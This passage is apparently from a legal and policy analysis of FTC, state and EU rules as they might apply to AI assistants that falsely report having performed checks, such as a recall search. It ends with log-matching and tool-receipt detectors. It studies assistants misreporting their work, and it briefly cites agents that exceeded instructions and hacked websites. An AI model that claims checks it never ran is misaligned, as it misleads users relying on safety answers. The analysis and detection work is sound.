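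In 2016 the FTC settled with General Motors and five dealership groups, including CarMax, over how they advertised car inspections, although the inspections had presumably taken place. General Motors promoted a "172-Point Vehicle Inspection and Reconditioning Process" for its certified used cars. Lithia Motors advertised an "exhaustive 160-checkpoint" inspection covering everything from the tires to the undercarriage. According to the FTC, some of the cars had open recalls, meaning unrepaired safety defects that the manufacturer had announced. One was an ignition switch defect that could affect power steering, braking and the airbags.

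Federal law allowed dealers to sell used cars with open recalls, so the FTC could not object to the sales themselves. It argued instead that the companies had told a half-truth. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Concerning Auto Recall Advertising Cases* (2016), the FTC explained that customers who read about a rigorous inspection would probably believe it included repairing any recalls, so the companies had to say clearly that the inspection might not include those repairs. CarMax had included a notice about open recalls in a television commercial, but the FTC described it as tiny type shown for three seconds.

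The orders last 20 years. They prohibit the companies from advertising inspections in this way unless the cars are free of recalls or the companies clearly disclose, close to the claim, that the cars may have open recalls and explain how to find out. The companies also had to write to recent customers. Consumers Union (2016), then the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, criticized the FTC for letting dealers keep calling cars with unrepaired defects safe as long as they disclosed the recalls.

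The FTC said in a footnote that the required notice would not necessarily protect a dealer who falsely claimed to have inspected particular cars. It said a false oral statement that a specific car has no recalls could also mislead despite the notice. These examples are close to variants A and B, which involve a car seat instead of a car. The footnote also supports the view that a general warning about mistakes cannot cure "I checked the recall database" when the assistant never did.

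The half-truth theory is more useful against an assistant that has done part of the job. If a coding agent reports a "full security review" after opening 60 of 100 files, a user may reasonably assume it reviewed all 100. But the FTC cited no consumer survey in its statement, and because the companies settled, no court tested its assumption about what buyers understand by "inspection". A developer could therefore demand better evidence of what users understand by "review".

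### What companies said about their AI products

The AI case most directly related to checking involves DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". Among other services, it advertised a tool that would check small businesses' websites for hundreds of federal and state law violations. DoNotPay said the tool needed only the owner's email address, and warned that the violations it detected could otherwise cost $125,000 in legal fees. The FTC alleged in its *Complaint*, issued in final form in January 2025, that the tool did no such analysis.

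The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay's employees had not tested the quality and accuracy of most of its legal features, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so. This supported a second charge, that DoNotPay's claims to work like a human lawyer were false or unsubstantiated. The FTC alleged that the claim about the website tool was false, not just unsubstantiated.

DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it paid $193,000 and had to email everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars DoNotPay from misrepresenting the product's ability to analyze "a website or any other Document" for violations of law, and requires it to have competent evidence for performance claims. The FTC built the case from advertisements, which it attached as dated screenshots. It did not allege that the tool's output had included an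 unsupported verification claim to a particular subscriber, such as "we scanned your site and found nothing".

Workado sold software that checked whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC alleged that Workado's model had been trained to classify only academic writing and that independent testing on general-purpose content found 53% accuracy. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of human and AI texts. According to the FTC, the final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any future accuracy claims.

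Nearly half of the verdicts customers received on blog posts may have been wrong. The FTC charged Workado over its advertised accuracy rate, which customers could use to judge how far to trust any verdict, and did not treat each wrong verdict as a deception.

The FTC brought two similar cases in late 2024. Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and other venues, and the FTC alleged that it had falsely claimed they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software was trained on millions of faces and had no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for its bias claim.

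The FTC's August 2025 suit against Air AI has less to do with verification. Air AI sold conversational software that it said could replace human sales and customer service staff, but the FTC objected mainly to the company's promises of earnings and refunds.

The "Active Listening" cases of 2026 come closer, because the companies lied about how their service worked. Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told advertisers that AI could identify likely buyers from what people said near their phones and other smart devices. According to Quartz (2026), the FTC found that the companies did not listen to anyone and only resold email lists from data brokers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that the FTC believed the companies would have broken the law even if the service had worked as advertised.

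Some of the advertisers may have gained customers, since a data broker's email list can still contain likely buyers, just as a parent may get a correct answer from an assistant that never searched. But the advertisers did not receive the process they had paid for. Cox Media Group agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. The FTC finalized the settlements in August, and The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) says the money is meant to repay affected customers part of what they spent.

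Only one of these marketing cases directly concerned hallucinations, and it came from a state. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate, and Pieces settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. If Pieces advertises such figures in future, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or to hire an independent auditor to confirm them.

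A severe hallucination rate depends on what the company counts as a severe hallucination and which summaries it examines, so a developer could advertise a very low, accurate rate and still mislead customers. The Texas settlement would address this by requiring disclosure of the definition and method alongside the rate. The FTC's proposed policy treats misstated hallucination rates similarly.

### When the product makes the claim

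The companies in the AI cases described so far made their claims in marketing, before the customer used the product. In the earlier seal cases, the claim was part of the product. The seal that shoppers saw was what ControlScan had sold to the shop, and that did not stop the FTC from charging the company over it. But ControlScan had fixed the seal's wording in advance, apart from the date, while an assistant composes a new answer each time.

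States have begun to act over chatbot output, though under different laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes attorneys general using existing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI products. One example is Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Some of these characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

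Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service, on May 1, 2026. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the board asks a court to stop the unlawful practice of medicine under the state's Medical Practice Act, which makes it illegal to practice medicine, or attempt to offer to practice it, without a license. The board does not have to show that anyone suffered an injury.

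The board's case depends on whether the company practiced or offered to practice medicine, so it avoids some of the hardest questions in a deception case, such as what a reasonable consumer would believe and who made the claim. In a deception case, Character Technologies could argue that nobody takes an invented character's medical degree seriously, or that a user wrote the character's description. The board's approach would not work for the car seat. Anyone may search a recall database, so an assistant that falsely says it has searched one breaks no licensing law.

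A false claim to be a doctor and the statement "I checked the recall database" both give the user a reason to rely on the answer that is separate from its content. But the claim to be a doctor is about who is speaking, and the activity log is evidence only of what the speaker did.

On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *Scoop* that they accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Because the alleged deception concerns the product in general, the suit is closer to the marketing cases than to a dispute over a single answer.

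None of these cases was brought because an AI assistant falsely said it had checked something, and DiResta's review of the FTC's AI cases describes no such case. The private suits over chatbot answers, *Moffatt* and *Walters*, concerned a refund policy and alleged defamation.

Part of the explanation is probably practical. Advertisements are public and the same for everyone, so the FTC could save DoNotPay's web pages and attach them to its complaint. An assistant's answer appears on one person's screen, and the company holds the log that would show it was misleading. People who are misled seldom have a reason to complain. TRUSTe missed reviews for about seven years, and shoppers who saw its seal could not have known. A parent who reads that a seat has not been recalled also cannot know whether the assistant checked, unless something goes wrong.

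Marketing cases also involve fewer legal risks, because the enforcer does not have to argue about whether the company is responsible for its model's words, whether Section 230 applies or whether the First Amendment protects the answer. If a developer advertises that its assistant always searches live records, the FTC can bring the case over the advertisement and use the false answers only as evidence. It would have to face those disputes if it pursued a company that makes no such promise but whose assistant regularly reports searches it did not run.

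The current FTC may also be reluctant to act. It has said hallucinations do not by themselves violate Section 5, and it withdrew the Rytr order partly to avoid burdening AI developers. Still, it has never said a company may let its product report checks that did not happen, and the seal cases suggest it would have grounds to object.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to the companies' disclosures that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, reached the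 internet and hacked outside websites.

Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies *civil investigative demands*, which are orders to hand over evidence before any lawsuit. Curi, citing a person familiar with the matter, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to compel testimony from senior executives and send demands to other AI organizations.

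The subjects Curi lists do not include false reports to ordinary users about checks. Many of the incidents occurred in tests of unreleased models, whose output no consumer read. To bring a deception case over them, the FTC would have to connect them to something the companies told customers, most likely about safety. That may be why it asked for the marketing materials. The FTC could investigate unfair practices without such a statement, but it would have to show substantial injury.

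The demands could still matter for verification claims because a company's records about its safeguards might include internal tests of how often its models misreport their own work. Testimony could also establish what its executives knew. The FTC could compare those records with the company's marketing and bring a case much like the one Texas brought against Pieces. A case over the answers themselves would also require logs of real conversations.

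### Remedies and the limits on money

The settlements have produced modest payments but detailed rules for future conduct:

| Case | Where the claim appeared | Money | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlScan | Seals on shops' websites | $102,000 from the founder; $750,000 judgment suspended | Removal of the seals |
| Tested Green | Certificates and marketing | None | No misstating whether or how far anyone evaluated a product |
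| TRUSTe | Program rules on its website | $200,000 | No misstating the certification process or timetable |
| Used-car inspections | Advertising | None | Recall notice beside inspection claims; letters to buyers |
| DoNotPay | Advertising | $193,000 | Evidence for performance claims; emails to subscribers |
| Evolv | Marketing | None | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision | Marketing | None | Testing before claims about accuracy or bias |
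| Workado | Advertising | None | Evidence for accuracy claims |
| "Active Listening" | Sales pitches to advertisers | $930,000 in total | Money intended for affected customers |
| Pieces Technologies | Marketing to hospitals | None | Explanation or audit of advertised error rates |

The amounts are small even for small companies. DoNotPay's payment equals about 5,400 of its two-month subscriptions, which cost $36 each. A payment this size would be trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic, and the conduct terms would matter far more.

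The law also limits the FTC's power to recover money. The agency sued ControlScan under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which courts for decades let it use to recover money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not monetary relief. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay and Cox Media Group did, but they now have less reason to agree to large sums.

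The main alternative is Section 19 of the Act, which lets the FTC seek money in two ways. The first applies when a company has broken certain FTC rules, such as the business opportunity rule the agency invoked against Air AI. That rule would not cover a false answer about a car seat recall. The second is slower because the FTC must first win an order in its own administrative process, then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

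This second route partly brings back the question of what the company knew. The FTC can show that "I checked the recall database" was deceptive without proving intent, but to recover money it would need evidence of how the company's conduct would have looked to a reasonable person at the time. A developer that had measured the false reports and passed up an inexpensive fix would be at much greater risk of having to pay than one that had not discovered the problem, which could again discourage companies from testing.

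The loss would also be hard to calculate. Many people use assistants without paying. A subscriber who pays $20 a month may have received hundreds of useful answers and one false report of a search, and it is unclear how much of the $20 the company should return. The false report might have caused a much larger loss, such as an injury to a child in a recalled seat, but that would normally be a matter for a private lawsuit.

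Civil penalties are potentially much larger, but the FTC generally cannot obtain them for an ordinary first violation of Section 5. It can once a company is under an order. The maximum for each violation was $16,000 when the FTC settled with ControlScan and $40,000 by the end of 2016, and it has since passed $50,000. If a developer already under an order gave customers 141 false reports of searches, and a court counted each one separately, the maximum at the 2016 rate would be $5.64 million. A popular assistant could produce far more false reports than that. Many state consumer protection laws allow penalties for a first violation, which gives attorneys general a stronger financial threat than the FTC has.

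Monetary penalties have little effect on a company that cannot pay them. ControlScan could not pay its judgment, and Character Technologies was in bankruptcy by October 2026. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case asking for protections in any sale of the business, because they were concerned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on children's use of its chatbots. FTC orders, such as those against Tested Green and DoNotPay, address this risk by binding a company's successors.

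Notices to customers could work unusually well for AI assistants, because a company that kept its logs could identify the users whose assistant reported a search that never ran. It could tell the parent, "On March 3 our assistant said it had checked this seat for recalls, but it had not." The car companies had to write to everyone who bought a certain kind of used car over several years, because any of those cars might have had an open recall. An AI company that deleted its logs might likewise have to warn every user who asked about a recall.

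However, the wording of the orders would need to change. DoNotPay's order covers statements made in connection with "advertising, promotion, offering for sale, or sale". A company could argue that this excludes answers to existing subscribers, because the sale is already over. Tested Green's order is somewhat broader because it also covers the "distribution" of a service. To be sure of covering a claim like "I checked the recall database", the FTC would have to write an order that expressly includes what the assistant tells its users.

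## What existing AI disclosure laws require

The FTC's cases rest on a general ban on deception that is much older than AI assistants. Several US states, the European Union and China have also passed disclosure laws specifically for AI. Some require companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine or to label machine-made content. Others prohibit false suggestions of professional standing or require disclosure of facts about the AI system.

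| Law | Who must comply | What the law requires | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Anyone using a bot online to deceive people for a sale or a vote | Disclose the bot | July 2019 | Up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
| Utah AI disclosure law | Businesses, when a customer clearly asks; licensed professionals in high-risk conversations | Disclose the AI | May 2024, revised May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation |
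| Maine chatbot law | Businesses whose chatbot could pass for a person | Clear and conspicuous notice | September 2025 | Up to $1,000 |
| California companion chatbot law | Operators of chatbots that can serve as social companions | Notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a person; reminders for minors | January 2026 | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless obvious | August 2, 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
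| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for older systems | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Businesses that use AI to make deepfakes or public-interest texts | Visible label, with exceptions | August 2, 2026 | Same |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI systems with over a million monthly users | Hidden marks on images, audio and video; free detection tool | August 2, 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
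| China's labeling rules | Online services that generate or distribute AI content | Visible labels and hidden metadata, including for text | September 2025 | Set by other laws |
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI systems | No suggestion that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | January 2026 | Action by licensing boards |
| California training-data law | Developers of generative AI systems | Published summary of training data | January 2026 | None in the law itself |
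| EU AI Act, training summaries | Providers of general-purpose models | Published summary of training content | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, instructions for use | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions covering accuracy and limitations | December 2027 or August 2028 | Same |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses using automated tools in important decisions about people | Notice beforehand; explanation after an adverse outcome | January 1, 2027 | Action by the attorney general |

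Under all of these laws, a company would have to give the parent the same notice or mark whether the assistant said "I checked the recall database" (variant A) or "I have not looked this up" (variant E).

### That the user is dealing with a machine

California's bot law of 2018 is the oldest of these laws and one of the narrowest. It covers someone who uses a bot intending to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so prompt a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability under this law. A company that openly sells its assistant as AI would therefore comply even if the assistant claimed to have run searches that it never ran.

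The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires a business to give notice if its chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, even if the business doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The law doesn't prescribe wording for the notice. A violation also violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act, and CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law* puts the penalty at up to $1,000. An enforcer would consider what a reasonable consumer believes, as in an FTC case, but only about whether the chatbot is human.

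In Utah, an ordinary business has to disclose that it uses AI only when a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person. Asking "Did you really look that up?" would not trigger this duty. Licensed professionals have to disclose their use of AI without being asked when a conversation is high-risk, for example when it involves sensitive information and medical or financial advice.

Companion chatbot laws address the risk that people become attached to software. California requires a notice if a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a person, and reminders at least every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. New York has required reminders every three hours for all users of AI companions since November 2025. A general-purpose assistant might fall within California's definition if it can meet a user's social needs, but the parent would learn nothing about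 recalls from the reminder.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has a broader purpose than these state laws. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the disclosure should help people avoid relying too much on a system and adjust their trust in its answers. However, the provider only has to tell people that the system is not human. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, although the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice.

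The Commission also expects AI agents to identify themselves as AI at key steps, including reporting and validation. An agent that reported that a workflow was "verified end-to-end" might have to add that it is an AI, but it would not have to say whether it had run the workflow. Coding assistants available only to professional developers don't have to give even the general notice, because the Commission considers it obvious that they are AI.

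These notices could make people more likely to believe a false claim that an answer was checked. A parent who knows that an answer came from software may be more likely to assume that it came from a database. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which users expected much the same.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the duties in Article 50 apply regardless of their status. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated July 20, said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions were ready. By November 5, the web page that publishes them, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted.

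### That a machine made the content

Marking laws deal with where a piece of content came from (*content provenance*), whereas whether an assistant ran a recall search concerns what someone or something did to produce or check an answer (*process provenance*).

The California AI Transparency Act requires a hidden mark that identifies the provider and the AI system and records when the system made the content. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026. The law covers images, video and audio but not text, so none of the written answers about the car seat would need a mark. Even if the law covered text, the time in the mark would show when the assistant wrote "None found", not how old the recall database was. Similarly, the daily date on ControlScan's seals did not show when the company had last checked a site.

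The EU's marking duty covers text. Providers must mark what their systems generate in a form that software can read, and make tools available to detect the mark. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to comply. It did not delay the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

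The Commission excludes much of what an activity log records from this duty, including reasoning steps and web requests or browser actions that people aren't meant to see. Source code is also exempt. Recital 133 of the Act mentions logging as one possible marking technique, but the Commission says providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain. The mark would therefore be the same whether the assistant had searched three recall databases or none.

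On June 10, 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a recognized way to meet the marking and labeling duties. The law firm Slaughter and May writes that the rules should, in theory, help users understand "which content has been touched by AI", but a parent using a chatbot already knows that its answers come from AI.

Article 50(4) requires businesses to visibly label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, which the Commission says include consumer safety. A business can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says this review must at least include fact-checking and can't be superficial or automated.

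Suppose a car seat retailer publishes an AI-written safety page stating that a model has not been recalled. If the page has no AI label, a reader who knows the AI Act's labelling rule could infer that a person checked the facts. A retailer that skipped both the label and the check would break the Act and might also mislead its customers. But it could comply by labelling the page, even if nobody checked the claim. The exemption from labelling requires human review, so a recall search by the assistant would not qualify.

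This rule wouldn't cover the answer to the parent's question. The Commission gives a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see as an example of text outside Article 50(4).

China's rules, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, require visible labels on several kinds of AI-generated content, including text from services that simulate human conversation or writing. The label can appear at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or beside it. Hidden metadata identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that made it. As in Europe, the parent would learn that the answer was AI-generated but not which sources, if any, were used to produce it.

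### False signs of professional standing

California's AB 489 prohibits terms, letters or phrases in an AI system or its advertising that indicate or imply that a licensed health professional is providing the system's advice, reports or assessments. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's health licensing boards enforce the law.

Like a ban on false verification claims, the law prohibits giving people a false reason to trust an answer. As in *Colgate-Palmolive*, the violation does not depend on whether the underlying claim, here the medical advice, is correct. The law covers the product as well as its advertising, so an enforcer would not have to argue that an answer to an existing customer counts as advertising.

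An assistant that told a patient "our pharmacist has reviewed this dose" when no pharmacist had would probably violate AB 489, because the wording implies that a licensed person provided the assessment. Saying "I checked this dose against the prescribing information" or "I checked the recall database" would probably not violate it, even if the assistant had checked nothing, because the assistant would be claiming a lookup rather than a license. A false claim that a certified car seat technician had inspected the seat would also fall outside the law, since such technicians are not licensed health professionals.

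### Facts about the system

California's training-data law requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a generative AI system, including when they collected it. The summary could help a careful parent who reads variant B, "It has not been recalled." If data collection ended last year, the model could not have learned about last month's recall from its training data. But the parent would have to find the summary on the developer's website, and it would not show whether the assistant had looked up newer information.

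The EU AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under separate rules, high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must also give deployers instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy and limitations.

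The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A consumer assistant that answers questions about recalls would probably not fall into either category. Even if it did, its logs would mainly help providers, deployers and authorities monitor it, and the Act would not require anyone to show them beside each answer.

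Colorado's new, narrower AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists employment, housing and lending among the areas covered. The law firm Baker Botts notes that a tool must also process personal data to be covered.

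Colorado's AI law could expose a false verification claim in some cases. Suppose a landlord rejects an applicant based on an AI assistant's false report that it contacted the applicant's previous landlord. According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, businesses must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse outcome and tell the person how to request technical details. The law also provides for correction rights and meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). An applicant who used these rights might discover that the assistant never contacted the previous landlord.

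The parent would get no such explanation, because answering a question about a car seat is not a decision about the parent's access to a job, a home or a loan. Even in the rental example, an applicant would get the explanation only after being rejected. If the landlord accepted an applicant because of an invented reference, the applicant would have no reason to investigate.

### Consumer law still applies

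The European Commission says that Article 50 of the AI Act leaves other consumer law in place, including the ban on misleading actions and omissions about a service's main characteristics. Complying with Article 50 does not show that a system's output is lawful. The Commission thus rejects a version of the argument that a company has told users what they need to know once it complies with an AI disclosure law. A company could display every notice the AI Act requires and still be liable if its assistant falsely tells a user, "I checked the recall database".

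Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office is solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against providers of most systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model. This would include ChatGPT, so the AI Office would handle a missing AI notice. National consumer authorities, such as Italy's AGCM, keep their own powers and would probably handle an assistant's false claim to have searched for recalls.

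Two US state laws also make it harder for a company to deny responsibility for what its assistant said. In Utah, a company accused of violating a statute enforced by the state's consumer protection agency cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. This removes much of the dispute over who made the statement, though it does not create a new ban on falsely claiming to have checked something. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in lawsuits over harm from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It could matter if a child were injured in a recalled seat that an assistant had said was safe.

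Executive Order 14365 may lead to challenges to these state laws, but a case about an invented search could still proceed under the general deceptive-practices statutes.

### Proposals and guidance that come closer

Two bills introduced in 2025 would require AI systems to give users warnings, but neither, as introduced, would require an assistant to disclose that it had not run a search. A New York bill would require generative AI systems to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Many assistants already display similar notices. The GUARD Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October, would require chatbots to state at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes that they are not human, and would prohibit them from claiming to be licensed professionals.

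*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on March 9, 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. They must make sure that the agent does not mislead customers through what it says or leaves out. A UK retailer would therefore have difficulty blaming its chatbot's developer if the chatbot claimed to have searched for recalls when it had not.

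In one of the CMA's examples, a service uses an AI agent to find customers the cheapest deals. The CMA says the business should tell customers clearly and prominently how much of the market the agent covered, which data it searched and how the results are limited. This goes beyond telling customers that they are dealing with a machine, because it describes the search behind the recommendation.

For a recall-checking service, the same approach would help most with variant D, "None found". The parent would learn which database the assistant had searched and, if the business treated the database's age as a limitation, that it was out of date. For variants B and C, an honest business would have to say that the assistant had searched no data. For variant A, an honest account of the data searched would contradict the assistant's claim, so the business would have to correct the answer.

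The CMA is also less forgiving of hallucinations than the FTC was in its July proposal. It tells businesses to test their agents, keep a person involved in checking results, and fix problems quickly. It warns that businesses that don't may break the law. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate customers. A company that knew its agent claimed searches it never ran, and didn't fix the problem, would struggle to argue that this was an unavoidable limitation of the technology.

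However, RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. A deal comparison service also exists to search the market, whereas a general-purpose assistant may answer some questions from training and look up others. The CMA does not say whether the developer of such an assistant would have to describe the assistant's search after every answer.

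It also leaves open whether a standing description would be enough. A comparison site could state on its home page that it searches 40 suppliers, which would give customers a fair idea of what it normally does. But if the search failed one afternoon and the agent recommended a deal anyway, the statement would be false for everyone who used the service then. A parent would be in the same position if a recall service named its database on its home page but the assistant had not searched it for this seat.

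## Disclosures of what was checked that developers could make

Developers could use the activity log to correct an answer before the parent reads it, to show the parent what the assistant did, or to settle a dispute afterward.

Existing AI laws require labels and hidden marks that a developer can add to finished text without knowing how the model produced it. But to record how the model produced the text, the developer has to start at the first tool call.

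The record also has to belong to the right claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attached genuine citations and logs to the wrong claims. Checking the citation and the log separately detected only 18% of these swaps. Detection rose to 99% when each record also fixed the exact wording of the claim and tied it to the source passage and the log.

### A rule that answers must match the log

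The most basic option is a consistency rule that bars an assistant from reporting an action missing from its activity log. OpenAI has published a similar aim. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, announces that the company has reorganized its rules for model behavior around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as truthfulness about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Such a document describes how a model should behave but doesn't detect answers that fall short.

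Software could do that after the model has written an answer and before the user sees it:

1. Find every verification claim in the answer and note the action, its object and the reported result. In variant A, these are a database search, this car seat and "no recall".
2. Look in the log for a completed call to a tool that can perform the action, with inputs that match the object.
3. If there is one, test whether the content it returned supports the reported result.
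4. Leave supported claims alone. For an unsupported claim, either run the missing check and rewrite the answer from the result, or rewrite the claim to describe what the assistant actually did. If the software can't decide, show the claim with a flag.

In symbols, let *L* be the log, and let a claim consist of an action *a*, an object *o* and a reported result *r*. The claim is supported if there is an entry *e* in *L* for which

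Does(*e*, *a*) ∧ About(*e*, *o*) ∧ Completed(*e*) ∧ Supports(*e*, *r*).

A single entry has to meet all four conditions. A search for a different seat fails the second, and a timed-out search for this seat fails the third.

*PCM* (2026), which describes a protocol for messages between agents, applies the third condition strictly. Only an attested record of a successful result proves that a call ran. If the only matching record is the agent's own report, or shows an attempt to connect but no connection, the claim is "unproven". If no record matches, the claim fails. A developer could use the same categories to decide which claims to rewrite and which to flag.

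The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Hu and colleagues altered valid records in nine ways, and their software rejected all 144 altered records. In 16 other trials, the records were intact but the source passage only resembled the claim, and a simple word-matching rule accepted all 16. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tested an auditing system that uses a separate model to judge claims needing interpretation. Removing that model cut costs by a third but lowered F1, a score that reflects both missed failures and false alarms, from 0.96 to 0.93.

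Two other prototypes rely on signed records of tool calls (*tool receipts*). In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the tools issues a receipt for each call. Each receipt contains the tool's name, coded fingerprints of the inputs and output, the number of results and selected facts, such as a price. The model cannot forge a receipt because it doesn't have the signing key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts similar recording software between the agent and its tools. A small model then looks for claims of completed actions in the answer and compares them with the receipts.

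| System | Test | False claims or faults caught | False alarms | Median or typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu | 1,800 simulated answers | 91% | 4% | 12 milliseconds |
| Maxwell | 250 benchmark answers | 97% | 10% | 18 milliseconds |
| Maxwell | 60 answers with live tools | 96% | 38% | 9 milliseconds |
| *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* | 637 pairs of agent runs, one faulty and one clean | 97% | 2% | 30 seconds |

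These figures are not directly comparable, and some are less reliable than they appear. Basu inserted false claims into otherwise correct answers, and the false claims assistants actually make may be subtler. The 91% figure is also hard to reconcile with Basu's results for six equally common kinds of false claim, which average 87% and range from 94% for invented tool calls to 78% for sources the assistant never fetched.

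Of Maxwell's 13 false alarms in the live test, six involved tools whose names the software did not recognize, and seven were honest reports of failure in the form "attempted X, but failed". Maxwell deliberately tolerates false alarms because each one only triggers a retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. A more serious problem is that a developer that trained a model against such a checker could teach it to stop admitting failures. The software also mainly detects claims of actions that change something, such as sending an email, so it would need adapting to catch a false claim to have searched for recalls.

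*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* also shows how much detecting faulty runs depends on access to the log. One rival system it tested judged each run from the agent's final response alone. That system flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart.

### What a consistency check would catch in a day

Suppose an assistant makes 50,000 verification claims a day, of which 10% are unsupported. A check catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 2% of the supported ones. The check would catch 50,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 4,500 unsupported claims and miss 500. It would also flag 45,000 × 0.02 = 900 supported claims. Among the claims that reached users without a flag, the unsupported share would be about 1.1%, down from 10% without the check.

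These numbers are invented, and the result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% unsupported, 2% false alarms | 4,500 | 500 | 900 | 83% |
| 1% unsupported, 2% false alarms | 450 | 50 | 990 | 31% |
| 10% unsupported, 10% false alarms | 4,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 50% |
| 10% unsupported, 38% false alarms | 4,500 | 500 | 17,100 | 21% |

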